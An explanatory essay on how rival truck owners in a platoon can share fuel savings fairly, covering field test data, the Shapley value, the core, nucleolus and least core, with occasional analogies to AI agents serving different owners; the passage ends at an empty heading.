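# Sharing gains and costs among AI agents with different owners: what truck platooning research teaches

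## Why does the truck in front need to be paid?

A truck platoon is a line of trucks that drive close together on a motorway under partly automated control. Radar and cameras on each truck track the vehicle ahead, and a radio link passes speed and braking data down the line within a fraction of a second, so the trucks behind can safely follow much more closely than human drivers could. The main attraction is that the trucks behind (the followers) meet less air resistance and use less fuel. The truck in front (the leader) meets almost as much air resistance as it would alone, and its driver still does all the driving. This hardly matters if one company owns the whole line, but if the trucks belong to rival companies, the company in front saves its competitors fuel and gets little back, so it has no reason to stay in front unless they pay.

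AI agents can end up in the same position. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that carries out long tasks for an owner, the person or firm it acts for (economists say "principal"). Suppose five firms each run an agent and sell products that depend on the same open-source software, which has started to corrupt data. Any of the agents could find the fault, but the search would take many hours of computing time, which its owner would have to pay for. Once one agent has found the fault, the other four can apply the repair at almost no cost. Each firm would therefore rather have a competitor's agent do the search, and all five products stay broken while they wait. The agent that searches is the leader, and the other four are followers. Trucks make a good first case because researchers can measure the gains in kilograms of diesel.

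### Where the saving comes from

A truck at motorway speed builds up high pressure on its front and leaves low pressure behind it. The difference holds the truck back, and it makes up most of the air resistance, or drag. McAuliffe, Croken and colleagues (2017), in *Fuel-Economy Testing of a Three-Vehicle Truck Platooning System*, estimate the force with the standard formula

drag = ½ · ρ · U² · C · A

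where ρ is the density of the air, U the speed, C a coefficient for the truck's shape and A its frontal area. For a loaded truck of 29,400 kg at 105 km/h the result is 3,090 newtons, against 1,740 newtons of rolling resistance from the tyres. So nearly two thirds of what the engine works against on a level road is air. Stegner, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Fuel Consumption Results from a Heterogeneous Four-Truck Platoon*, use a rougher rule: drag accounts for about half of a heavy truck's fuel, so a 20% cut in drag saves about 10% of the fuel.

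A follower drives in the leader's wake, where the air is already moving forward, so less pressure builds up on its front. The wake stretches a long way back. The follower also pushes a short cushion of high-pressure air ahead of itself, which gives the leader a slight push from behind if the follower is close enough. McAuliffe, Lammert and colleagues (2018), in *Influences on Energy Savings of Heavy Trucks Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested gaps from 4 to 87 metres and found no consistent saving for the lead truck beyond 20 metres. A truck in the middle of a tight platoon benefits from both effects.

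### What the tests measured

In the 2017 test, McAuliffe and colleagues fitted three identical trucks with removable fuel tanks, drove them around a track in Québec for 103 km at a time, and weighed the tanks before and after each run. A control truck drove the same laps well away from the others. This comparison was necessary because the control truck's fuel consumption varied by more than 7% between runs as wind and temperature changed, about as much as the saving being tested. At gaps of 17 to 44 metres, the middle truck saved about 6 to 10% and the last truck about 10 to 12%. The lead truck never saved more than 1.6%, and its saving was mostly indistinguishable from zero.

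Other studies show the same imbalance, with somewhat larger savings for the trucks behind. *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning* (Bai, Ru and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier field tests the trucks behind saved 10 to 18% and the leader saved less than 2% once the gap exceeded 15 metres. The leader saves more at shorter gaps. The table also includes an on-road test of two trucks that the US Federal Highway Administration describes, and the figures that the North American Council for Freight Efficiency (NACFE) gives fleet managers in *Two-Truck Platooning*.

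| Test | Gap | Fuel saved in front | Fuel saved behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), three trucks, 105 km/h | 4 m | 10% | 17% middle, 11% last |
| Federal Highway Administration, two trucks | 9 m | about 5% | up to 10% |
| Stegner and colleagues, four trucks, 72 km/h | 11 m | 4.0% | 10.2% second truck |
| NACFE, two trucks | 12–15 m | 4% | 10% |
| McAuliffe and colleagues (2017), three trucks, 105 km/h | 17 m | 0.3–1.4% | 7–10% middle, 11–12% last |
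| Stegner and colleagues, four trucks, 72 km/h | 30 m | −0.9% | 11.4% second truck |
| McAuliffe and colleagues (2017), three trucks, 105 km/h | 44 m | 0–0.3% | 6–7% middle, about 10% last |
| McAuliffe and colleagues (2018), three trucks, 105 km/h | 87 m | none measurable | 6% middle, 8% last |

When the gap between trucks is 4 metres, the first and last trucks save nearly the same amount of fuel, so the leader has little reason to complain. But few people expect trucks to drive that close together in ordinary traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's fact sheet *Automated Vehicles* (2018) cites Californian researchers who thought that gaps of 3 to 6 metres would probably need dedicated truck lanes, because other cars could not change lanes across the platoon and the trucks would struggle to react safely in an emergency. The leader's disadvantage therefore comes from both physics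 and the gaps that public roads allow.

The total saving is also smaller on real roads. NACFE lowers an average saving across two trucks from 7% to about 4% to allow for traffic, terrain and the time that equipped trucks spend outside a platoon. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (Jiang and Shahbakhti, 2023) reports worse results from a trial on the highway between Calgary and Edmonton. The follower used 5.8% less fuel than the leader on flat road but 10.7% more on hills, where it kept changing engine power. Even the flat-road figure may include no gain from platooning, since the lead truck used 8.3% more fuel than the other when they drove far apart. The trial does not overturn the track results, because the gaps between the trucks were long (3 to 5 seconds) and each average rests on five trips. But it suggests that if followers always had to pay,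 a truck would sometimes pay for a stretch on which platooning increased its fuel use.

### The driver's effort

The front and following positions differ in driver workload as well as fuel use. Sun and Yin (2021), in *Decentralized game-theoretical approaches for behaviorally-stable and efficient vehicle platooning*, point out that the driver in front controls both speed and steering, while a driver behind only has to steer. In the more automated system that Castritius, Schubert and colleagues (2021) studied on a German motorway in *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving*, the driver behind only has to monitor. Leading is about as tiring as driving alone, but following is supposed to be easier, so the leader's disadvantage is mostly in missing out on that relief.

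It is hard to say how much easier following is than leading. Ten professional drivers took part in the German study, and they reported no more sleepiness when platooning than when driving alone. Lead drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did on solo drives, though complete data existed for only six people. Following also demanded attention, and drivers behind spent about 42% of their viewing time on the display when the trucks uncoupled. *A Physiological Evaluation of Driver Workload in the Lead Vehicle* (2025) found higher skin temperature in lead drivers on a Japanese expressway but no change in heart-rate variability. This is weak evidence of strain, because the study had only three drivers and did not control for the outside temperature. McAuliffe and colleagues also say their system gives the lead driver no special responsibilities.

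So the difference in driving effort is probably real but modest. It still matters for payment because nobody can measure it the way they measure fuel use. Sun and Yin assume that all parties can calculate the fuel savings, but that only each party knows how much it values easier driving.

### One owner or two

In this invented example, two identical trucks platoon over a stretch of motorway. The following truck saves €10 of fuel. The lead truck saves no fuel and bears a €1 cost for extra attention. Together the trucks are €9 better off than if they drove separately.

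A firm that owns both trucks puts either one in front and keeps the €9. If two rival firms own one truck each, whichever leads is €1 worse off than if it had driven alone. Each firm therefore agrees to a platoon only if the other leads, so both drive alone and neither gets any of the €9. If leading instead brought a small gain, say €1, each firm would accept the front position if it had to. But it would still hold out for the €10 from following, and a firm stuck in front would have reason to drop back later.

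The remedy is a transfer, which is a payment from one group member to another. Sun and Yin model the leader as the seller of a service and the follower as the buyer. In the example with the €1 cost, any transfer between €1 and €10 leaves both firms better off than driving alone, but it may not keep the platoon together. If B pays A €3 to lead, A ends up with €2 and B with €7, so A would rather follow and pay the €3. At €5.50, each firm ends up with €4.50 whichever position it takes, and neither has a reason to leave or swap. With identical trucks, the right transfer is half the difference between what following and leading are worth.

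Economists call any set of members that could cooperate a coalition, from a single truck to all of them. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the most its members can gain together without outsiders. Here v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 and v(A and B) = €9. Bai and colleagues leave out driver effort and assume that the leader saves nothing, so for n identical trucks that each save ε when following, the value is ε(n − 1). They also assume that members can divide this value in any way, which is true of money but less obviously true of a driver's rest.

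A payment scheme should meet several conditions. Individual rationality means that no member does worse by joining than by staying alone. The platoon without a transfer fails this condition because the leader loses €1. Budget balance means that transfers sum to zero, so A receives exactly what B pays and no outsider subsidises the platoon or takes a cut. Incentive compatibility means that no member gains by misstating its costs or preferences. This last condition is the difficult one, because if the firms set the transfer from declared costs, A can say that leading costs it €3 rather than €1 and collect more. With three or more trucks, the firms must also decide what share each deserves, usually with the Shapley value, and can use the core to check whether some trucks would do better to leave and form their own platoon.

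A transfer also addresses only one of rival firms' reasons for not platooning together. One fleet manager told NACFE that, at least at first, "we will not platoon with anyone else", and another worried about lawsuits. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that a truck looking for partners needs to know where others are going, which may be hard to learn from a competitor.

### Is the follower a free rider?

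The follower resembles a free rider, someone who benefits from joint work without sharing its cost. But the classic free-rider problem concerns public goods, such as clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they helped provide them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, everyone can hold back so that nobody produces the good, or some can contribute while others enjoy the result, and the group produces the good inefficiently.

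The air gets cleaner with each additional household that stops burning coal, but a platoon gains nothing from a second leader. The follower also contributes, since there would be no saving to share without a truck behind. The two firms disagree about who takes which position, and they can settle that with a price.

The price only works if the leader can refuse a follower who will not pay. In the system that Castritius and colleagues studied, the driver behind sends a request, and the trucks couple only if the driver in front accepts. The system that McAuliffe and colleagues tested in 2018 is designed differently, and trucks join and leave it without permission. Even a leader who can refuse can withhold only part of the saving. In the 2018 tests, the last of three trucks saved about 13% of its fuel at gaps of 12 and 17 metres, and it still saved 8% at 87 metres, a distance at which trucks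 often follow one another in normal traffic. The leader can therefore withhold only the remaining five percentage points or so, which depend on close, coordinated driving. Any truck that happens to be behind gets the other eight as a free rider, although this costs the leader nothing. The software repair has a similar limit, set by time instead of distance, because the firm that found the fault can ask the others to pay only until it publishes the fix.

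## What is a fair share of the savings?

The owners of two identical trucks can agree on half each, because neither has a reason to claim more. Dividing the savings among five trucks is harder, because some may save more than others by following, and some may cost less to put in front. Economists usually start from the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It pays each member the value it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

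### Averaging over every order

If trucks join a platoon one at a time, the first adds no saving, because one truck cannot platoon, and every later truck adds some. If the owners paid each truck what it added on arrival, the first would get nothing merely for being early. Paying each truck the average of what it adds across all possible joining orders avoids this problem.

The two trucks gain €9 together and nothing apart. Truck A adds €0 if it joins first and €9 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, €4.50. Truck B's is the same. A transfer of €5.50 to the leader produces this division.

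For a group of n members, the Shapley value of member i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and s is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With five trucks, for example, two particular trucks (and no others) arrive before i in 2! · 2! = 4 of the 120 orders. The second bracket is the value i adds by joining S. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described the result as a member's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

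Suppose n identical trucks form a platoon in which each follower saves ε and the leader saves nothing. A truck adds ε in every joining order except those where it comes first, which are one in n, so its share is ε(1 − 1/n). The n shares are equal and add up to ε(n − 1), the platoon's total savings. To reach this split, each follower pays the leader ε/n. In a platoon of five diesel trucks where each follower saves €21, each follower pays €4.20 and the leader collects €16.80.

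### The four conditions

Shapley started from four conditions that a fair rule should meet and proved that this average is the only rule that meets them all. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) lists the conditions, and each has a plain meaning for trucks.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole group. The owners divide all the money that the platoon saves.
- Symmetry: two members that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share. Two diesel trucks with equal fuel savings earn the same, whoever owns them and whichever drives in front.
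- Nothing for a member that adds nothing: a truck with a broken radio link, which can neither lead nor follow closely, earns nothing, however large its owner's fleet.
- Additivity: a member's share of two gains combined equals its share of one plus its share of the other. A truck that platoons on Monday and Tuesday earns the same total whether the owners settle up every evening or once a week.

Serrano finds the proof surprising, because the conditions barely mention added value and yet lead to a rule based entirely on it. He also thinks additivity has the weakest ethical claim of the four, and calls it a mathematical property that simplifies the calculation. But the economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. He kept efficiency and symmetry, and replaced the other two conditions, additivity and the one about members that add nothing,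 with the requirement that a member's pay depend only on what it adds to each coalition. So anyone who rejects the Shapley value must either reject efficiency or symmetry, or hold that pay should depend on something besides added value.

Additivity also has a practical use that Serrano does not discuss: it keeps each owner's share the same however often the owners settle. *Gain sharing in horizontal logistic collaboration* (Defryn, Vanovermeire and colleagues, 2014) studied three traders at a Belgian fruit and vegetable auction who sent their goods on shared trucks and saved €2,068 in eight weeks. It divided the savings day by day under several rules, then divided the eight-week total under the same rules. The two sets of Shapley shares matched to within a euro. Under the traders' own rule, which is based on the number of pallets each trader ships, the smallest trader would get €361 if they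 settled daily and €193 if they settled once at the end. Owners using a rule like that would also have to negotiate how often to settle.

### Electric trucks in front, diesel trucks behind

Bai and colleagues apply the Shapley value to platoons that mix electric and diesel trucks, each owned by a different firm. They assume that following cuts any truck's energy use by 10%. An electric truck saves less money because its energy costs less per kilometre. At the prices they use, an electric follower saves 4.8 cents per kilometre and a diesel follower 7 cents, or €14.40 and €21 over a 300 km trip.

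Whichever truck leads gives up what it would have saved by following. The group therefore saves most when the truck with the least to give up goes in front, which here means an electric one. Write e for an electric follower's saving, d for a diesel follower's, and E and D for the number of electric and diesel trucks in a coalition S. The value function is then

v(S) = e(E − 1) + dD, if S includes at least one electric truck

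v(S) = d(D − 1), if S has only diesel trucks

If energy prices changed so that diesel followers saved less than electric ones, a diesel truck should lead instead. The ranking also depends on the assumption that every truck has enough fuel or battery to finish the trip alone, so extra range has no value. If following spared an electric truck a charging stop, it might save more than the reduction in its electricity bill, and it might be better not to have it lead.

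The value function covers a single platoon, which Bai and colleagues limit to 15 trucks in their simulations. A larger number of trucks must form several platoons, each with its own leader. *Optimal Platoon Formation and Stable Benefit Allocation in Mixed-Energy Truck Fleets* (Bai, Ru and Malikopoulos, 2025) derives which groupings save the most.

The worked example has two electric and three diesel trucks. With an electric truck in front, the platoon saves €14.40 on the electric follower and €21 on each of the three diesel followers, or €77.40 in total. With a diesel truck in front, it would save only €70.80. Splitting the five trucks up saves at most €63, because each extra platoon needs another leader, and neither a leader nor a truck on its own saves anything.

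The shares follow from asking what each truck adds when it arrives. A diesel truck adds €21 unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of five, so its share is 4/5 × €21 = €16.80. For an electric truck there are more possibilities:

- In one fifth of the orders it comes first and adds nothing.
- In half of the orders the other electric truck is already there. The new arrival becomes a follower and adds €14.40.
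- In the remaining three tenths, only diesel trucks are there. The electric truck takes over the lead, and the diesel truck that would have led can follow and save €21.

Its share is therefore 1/2 × €14.40 + 3/10 × €21 = €7.20 + €6.30 = €13.50. Bai and colleagues prove the general formulas for a platoon of n trucks with at least one electric truck:

diesel share = d(1 − 1/n)

electric share = e(1 − 1/E) + dD/(nE)

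The five shares add up to the full €77.40 (2 × €13.50 + 3 × €16.80). Each follower keeps its share and pays the rest of its saving to the leader.

| Truck | Saves on the trip | Payment | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric leader | €0 | receives €13.50 | €13.50 |
| Electric follower | €14.40 | pays €0.90 | €13.50 |
| Each diesel follower | €21.00 | pays €4.20 | €16.80 |

Both electric trucks receive €13.50, so their owners have no reason to argue about which one leads. The figure depends on how scarce electric trucks are. If only one of the five trucks were electric, it would lead and receive €16.80, more than the €14.40 it could save as a follower. If four were electric, each would receive €11.85. Part of an electric truck's share is credit for letting a diesel truck follow, and the formula gives that credit less often when other electric trucks could lead instead.

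### Other ways to divide €77.40

If all five trucks could follow, together they would save €91.80. One has to lead, so the group saves €14.40 less. Any sharing rule determines how much of this €14.40 each truck gives up.

| Rule | Each electric truck gets | Each diesel truck gets | Each electric truck gives up | Each diesel truck gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | €15.48 | €15.48 | −€1.08 | €5.52 |
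| Shapley value | €13.50 | €16.80 | €0.90 | €4.20 |
| Proportional to savings as a follower | €12.14 | €17.71 | €2.26 | €3.29 |
| Nucleolus | €11.52 | €18.12 | €2.88 | €2.88 |

Identical trucks usually split the savings equally, which matches the Shapley value. In the mixed platoon, an equal split gives the electric follower €1.08 more than that truck adds, so the other four trucks would do better without it. The proportional rule gives each truck what it would save as a follower, reduced by the same percentage for all, about 16%.

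The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A coalition's complaint is the amount it would gain by leaving, which is negative if it would lose. In this platoon, the nucleolus splits the €14.40 into five equal parts.

The Shapley value and the nucleolus divide the benefit of a cheap leader differently. In a platoon of five diesel trucks, the leader would give up €21, or €4.20 per truck. Replacing two of them with electric trucks lowers the cost of leading by €6.60. Under the Shapley value, the diesel trucks still give up €4.20 each, so the electric trucks keep the entire €6.60. The electric trucks' owners can argue that this is right because the cost fell only when their trucks joined. A diesel owner can answer that two electric trucks alone would have only €14.40 to share, or €7.20 each, so even under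 the nucleolus they gain much more by platooning with diesel trucks. The four conditions do little to settle this, because the nucleolus fails only additivity, which Serrano considers the ethically weakest of them.

Bai and colleagues compare their proposal with several rules in simulated platoons of 12 trucks. They measure unfairness as the average percentage by which shares differ from the Shapley value. By this measure, an equal split is off by more than 100% in some platoons. The comparison is useful to someone who already accepts the Shapley value, but it cannot show that the Shapley value is the fairest rule, because the measure gives it zero unfairness by definition.

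The choice of rule moved a lot of money in the Belgian case. Trader A shipped 61% of the pallets, but often in full trucks that had no room for anyone else's goods. Trader B sent smaller loads regularly, which were easy to combine, and C shipped only 9%. Defryn and colleagues calculated how much each would get of the €2,068:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of pallets | €1,264 | €611 | €193 |
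| Savings as equal as possible in percentage terms | €1,005 | €793 | €269 |
| Nucleolus | €846 | €757 | €464 |
| Shapley value | €684 | €890 | €494 |

Trader A gets nearly twice as much under the pallet count as under the Shapley value. Trader B gets half as much as A under the pallet count, but more than A under the Shapley value. The traders chose the pallet count because it was simple and transparent, and because it encouraged everyone to place larger orders, a reason that has little to do with what each trader deserves. Defryn and colleagues conclude that partners should decide what behaviour they want to encourage and choose a rule that encourages it. The Shapley value would reward loads that combine well, which helps the group more directly than size does, but traders cannot check their shares by counting pallets.

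### What people think is fair

Experiments suggest that many people would find the Shapley value too unequal. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked people with no stake in the outcome to divide money among three recipients. The people dividing the money knew what each pair of recipients could earn and what all three could earn together. On average, their divisions lay between an equal split and the Shapley value, with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value. It made little difference whether the recipients had earned their positions in a quiz or received them at random.

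The weight was about 50% larger in a version with a story about three musicians. In one case, the trio can earn $900. The first and second musicians can earn $800 together, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400, and none of them can earn anything alone. The Shapley value gives them $400, $300 and $200. Weights like those in the experiment would give them about $355, $300 and $245. The participants also paid members who added nothing to any group, which breaks Shapley's third condition.

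d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, found a larger gap when members could also earn something alone. About 75 online workers in each of two experiments divided gold among three fictional video-game players. They put far more weight on what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In one game it gave players A and B equal shares of 60 pieces of gold, but A could earn 2 pieces alone and B none, and most people who departed from an equal split favoured A. Their divisions broke additivity too.

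Platooning is closer to the first experiment, because a truck gains nothing from it alone. With a weight of 37% on the Shapley value, each electric truck in the five-truck case would get about €14.75 and each diesel truck about €15.97. But hauliers may not reason like these participants, who were dividing other people's money. An owner who has to pay a competitor €4.20 will probably examine the reasons for the payment more closely.

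### Platoons that never form

To calculate Shapley values for five trucks, the owners need the value of all 31 possible coalitions. Thirty of these never drive as a separate group, so someone has to estimate, for example, what the three diesel trucks would have saved without the two electric ones.

Bai and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by assuming that all trucks of one type save the same amount, so two numbers determine every value. They acknowledge that real savings vary with the truck, the conditions and (as in the track tests) the position in the platoon, and that a firm may keep its figures private. Defryn and colleagues could look up what any combination of the Belgian traders would have paid, because the transport company charged from an agreed price list based on the number of pallets.

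Without a price list or a reliable formula, the owners must estimate the missing values, and each has a stake in which estimates they use. A diesel owner in the five-truck platoon gains if the others believe that diesel followers save €25 in platoons nobody has tried. For AI agents, finding a missing value may mean running the whole task again with a different team.

### The cost of computing the shares

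The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new member. Five trucks can form 31 coalitions, 15 trucks can form 32,767, and a group of 40 could form more than a trillion. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that computing the Shapley value exactly is "#P-hard" in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

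This limit applies to the general case, and many particular cases are easy. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (2022) points out that fast methods exist for several classes of game. Platoons with two types of truck are one example, since the formulas of Bai and colleagues take a few multiplications however many trucks there are. These formulas don't work when every truck has its own saving for every position.

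The standard reply in such cases is sampling, a method that *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) develops. Instead of going through every order, a program draws some orders at random, records what each member adds in them, and takes the average. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives a bound on the error. If no member ever adds or removes more than R, and the program draws K orders, then for any one member

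probability of an error of δ or more ≤ 2 · exp(−Kδ² / 2R²)

With R = €21, about 3,250 random orders are enough to estimate a truck's share to within €1 with 95% confidence. The program needs four times as many to get within 50 cents. The number of members does not appear in the bound, though R may grow with the group if one member can be critical to everyone else's work.

Sampling does not save work for small groups. Each order of 15 trucks involves 15 coalitions, so 3,250 orders could mean looking up nearly 49,000 values, more than the 32,767 that an exact calculation needs. With 40 members, the same number of orders involves at most 130,000 values instead of a trillion. But each value still has to be found, and *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) identifies this as the common bottleneck. The arithmetic is negligible, while finding the value of one coalition can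 mean running a complex model or retraining it on a large amount of data.

Rival owners also have to trust whoever draws the orders. In the five-truck platoon, a diesel truck adds nothing when it comes first and €21 in any other place, so a firm that could keep its truck out of first place would raise its estimated share from €16.80 to €21. *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games* (2024) presents procedures for participants to generate the random orders jointly. The resulting estimates stay close to the Shapley value even if some participants try to manipulate the draw, as long as there is a limit on how much they can break the rules.

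## When will a group break up even though cooperation pays?

The Shapley value averages over every possible joining order, but an owner who is thinking of leaving compares its present share with what it could get from one particular alternative, such as the same platoon without one of the other trucks. A group that divides its savings by Shapley value may therefore break up even though no smaller group could save as much.

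### The core

Economists check for this with the core, which is the set of divisions under which no coalition could gain more by leaving. Write N for the whole group and x(i) for the amount that member i receives. A division is in the core if

sum of x(i) over all members of N = v(N)

sum of x(i) over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every coalition S

In words, the members divide exactly what the group saves, and every coalition already receives at least what it could save by itself. This puts a ceiling on each share, because no member can receive more than it adds to all the others:

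x(i) ≤ v(N) − v(N without i)

If a member received more than that, the others could drop it and share the difference.

In the platoon of two electric and three diesel trucks, the Shapley shares are €13.50 for each electric truck and €16.80 for each diesel truck, below their ceilings of €14.40 and €21. No other coalition would do better on its own either, so the Shapley split is in the core. The equal split is not in the core, because it pays the electric trucks more than their ceiling.

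The core usually contains many divisions, and some of them look unfair. In this platoon, one of them lets every follower keep its whole saving and gives the leader nothing. The leader would also save nothing alone, and no group could save more by leaving with the leader. So the core guarantees a leader only what it could get elsewhere, which may be very little. If leading had a cost, the others would have to cover at least that cost.

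### The fifth diesel truck

Bai and colleagues prove that the Shapley shares are always in the core if all the trucks are of one type or if only one of them is electric. For platoons with two or more electric trucks, they give a condition:

e/d ≥ D/n

An electric follower's saving, as a fraction of a diesel follower's (e/d), must be at least the diesel share of the platoon (D/n).

The ceiling explains why. If another electric truck can lead, an electric truck adds only e, its saving as a follower, to the rest of the group. Its Shapley share also includes credit for letting a diesel truck follow, and exceeds e whenever dD/n exceeds e. Bai and colleagues present the condition as sufficient for stability, but the same comparison shows that it is also necessary, because the other trucks gain by dropping an electric one if it fails.

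At the paper's energy prices, e/d is about 0.69. Two electric trucks can therefore platoon with four diesel trucks, which make up 0.67 of the group, but a fifth diesel truck raises that share to 0.71, which exceeds e/d. Even with four, the margin is only 20 cents, so a small change in the price of electricity could remove it.

A platoon of two electric trucks and five diesel trucks saves €14.40 + 5 × €21 = €119.40. The Shapley value gives each electric truck €14.70 and each diesel truck €18.00. The electric truck that follows keeps the €14.40 it saves on electricity and collects another €0.30 from the group because it could have led. The other six trucks share the remaining €104.70. If they drop it, the other electric truck leads the five diesel trucks and the six save €105, so they gain €0.30. An AI agent would be in the same weak position if another agent in its group could do its work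 equally well.

The breakaway would destroy €14.40 of savings so that six trucks could gain five cents each. It would also be hard to organise. If the six applied the Shapley value again, each would get €17.50. The electric leader would gain €2.80 and every diesel truck would lose 50 cents, so the diesel owners would refuse unless the leader first agreed to share its gain. The owner of the unwanted truck would lose €14.70 and would probably offer to accept less to prevent the split. When a division is outside the core, the owners have a reason to renegotiate it, but the platoon may well stay together.

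### A stable division and its cost in fairness

For platoons that fail the condition, Bai and colleagues propose a substitute. The leader takes a fraction ξ of everything the platoon saves, and each follower keeps the fraction 1 − ξ of its own saving. They prove that the result is in the core as long as the leader gets no more than e, and they choose the largest ξ that respects this limit:

ξ = e / [e(E − 1) + dD]

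For the seven trucks, two electric (E = 2) and five diesel (D = 5), ξ is 14.40/119.40, or about 12%. The leader gets €14.40, the other electric truck €12.66 and each diesel truck €18.47, so no coalition can now gain by leaving.

The substitute violates symmetry, one of Shapley's four conditions. The electric trucks are identical, but the one in front earns €1.74 more than the one behind. By Bai and colleagues' measure of unfairness, the shares differ from the Shapley value by about 4% on average. They also prove that this average always stays below 100%, but this is a weak guarantee because shares could still be off by half.

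They describe the substitute as the stable division with the least unfairness, but their proof compares only divisions of this form. A simpler rule does better. It pays every electric truck €14.40, the most the core allows, and divides the rest equally among the diesel trucks, which get €18.12 each. This division is also in the core, treats identical trucks alike, and comes within about 1% of the Shapley value.

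| Division of €119.40 | Electric leader | Electric follower | Each diesel truck | In the core? | Average difference from Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | €14.70 | €14.70 | €18.00 | No | 0% |
| Substitute of Bai and colleagues | €14.40 | €12.66 | €18.47 | Yes | 4% |
| Both electric trucks at the ceiling | €14.40 | €14.40 | €18.12 | Yes | 1% |

The simpler rule works in every platoon that fails the condition, so in this model stability requires little loss of fairness. But the two often conflict. Bai and colleagues simulated 12 trucks, one to ten of them diesel, with e/d between 0.1 and 0.9. By their condition, the Shapley shares are in the core in only 50 of the 90 settings. Most of the other 40 have many diesel trucks and electric trucks that save very little by following.

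### When one truck has no partner

In the cases so far, every truck could join the same platoon, and some stable division always existed. A limit on platoon length can remove this guarantee.

Suppose three identical trucks, A, B and C, wait at a depot, and the road authority allows platoons of at most two. Any pair saves €21, and a truck on its own saves nothing. All three together also save only €21, since one has to drive alone. If A and B pair up and take €10.50 each, C can offer B €12 to switch and keep €9. A, now alone, can then offer C €11, and the counteroffers can continue without end.

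No division of the €21 can prevent this. A division is in the core only if each of the three pairs receives at least €21. Adding up these three requirements counts every truck twice, so the trucks would need at least €63 / 2 = €31.50 in total. They have only €21, so the core is empty.

The least core is the usual fallback. It contains the divisions that make the largest gain from leaving as small as possible. Formally, it uses the smallest number ε for which some division satisfies

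sum of x(i) over the members of S ≥ v(S) − ε, for every coalition S

If money can pass between platoons, a split of €7 each keeps the largest gain from leaving as small as possible. Any pair then receives €14 but could get €21 by leaving, a gain of €7. An unequal split would give some pair less than €14 and so a larger gain. The equal split requires A and B to each pay €3.50 to C, which drives alone and does nothing for them on this trip. If the trucks in a platoon share only their own savings, C gets nothing and the best split gives A and B €10.50 each. A and C together then receive €10.50 but could get €21, so the largest gain from leaving rises to €10.50.

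On these figures, the equal division will last if breaking away costs a pair more than €7, through a missed delivery slot or a contractual penalty. The owners could also take turns driving alone. Over three trips, each truck would platoon twice and drive alone once, averaging €7 per trip with no payment to the truck that drives alone. But each owner would have to trust the others to keep to the rota when its turn came to join a pair.

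### Nine trucks under different limits

In their December 2025 paper on size limits, Bai and colleagues calculate the least-core shares for a larger fleet of three electric and six diesel trucks, paying every truck of a type the same. The fleet saves most when it forms as few platoons as the limit permits, with electric trucks in front. The shares below are in cents per kilometre.

| Largest platoon allowed | Platoons formed | Fleet saves | Each electric truck gets | Each diesel truck gets | Largest gain from leaving |
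|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 42.0 | 3.93 | 5.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 42.0 | 3.20 | 5.40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 46.8 | 3.73 | 5.93 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 2 | 46.8 | 3.73 | 5.93 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 2 | 46.8 | 3.73 | 5.93 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 46.8 | 3.73 | 5.93 | 3.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 51.6 | 4.27 | 6.47 | 0 |

With nine trucks, a stable division of the gains exists when the platoon size limit is three or nine, because the trucks then fill their platoons exactly. At limits between three and nine, some platoon has empty places, and a group of trucks can break away and leave the others to fill the short platoon.

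Raising the platoon size limit from five trucks to eight saves nothing extra, because the nine trucks still need two platoons, but it makes the arrangement steadily less stable. With a limit of eight, the owners could leave out one electric truck and put the rest in a single platoon. Those eight trucks would save 46.8 cents, the same as all nine save in two platoons, so the others would gain whatever share the ninth truck receives by dropping it.

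Bai and colleagues measure stability with an index. They take the largest gain from leaving as a percentage of the whole fleet's savings and subtract it from 100%. The index never falls below 92%, but it makes the fleet look more stable than it is, because only the trucks that leave receive the gain. With a limit of four, for example, the index is 96%, yet one electric and three diesel trucks that together receive 19.4 cents could get 21 cents by leaving, which is 8% more.

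The calculation also balances payments only across the whole fleet, although the paper's definition of the least core requires each platoon to divide its own savings. With at most four trucks per platoon, Bai and colleagues form platoons of four, three and two. The platoon of two saves 7 cents, but its members receive 8.6, so the platoon of four has to pay them the other 1.6. Rival firms may resist paying trucks in a platoon they don't belong to. Three platoons of three, each with an electric leader, would avoid these payments. They would save the same 42 cents in total, and each could pay its members the same shares from its own savings.

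Unpaid leaders also become a problem once there are several platoons, because they can then leave and form a platoon together. Three unpaid electric leaders can save 9.6 cents this way. In the simulations, the rules that paid leaders nothing were among the least stable at most of the limits. Paying leaders a fixed percentage of their platoon's savings worked better, but only near the right percentage. If the percentage was too high, the followers had the stronger reason to leave.

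### Alliances of many carriers

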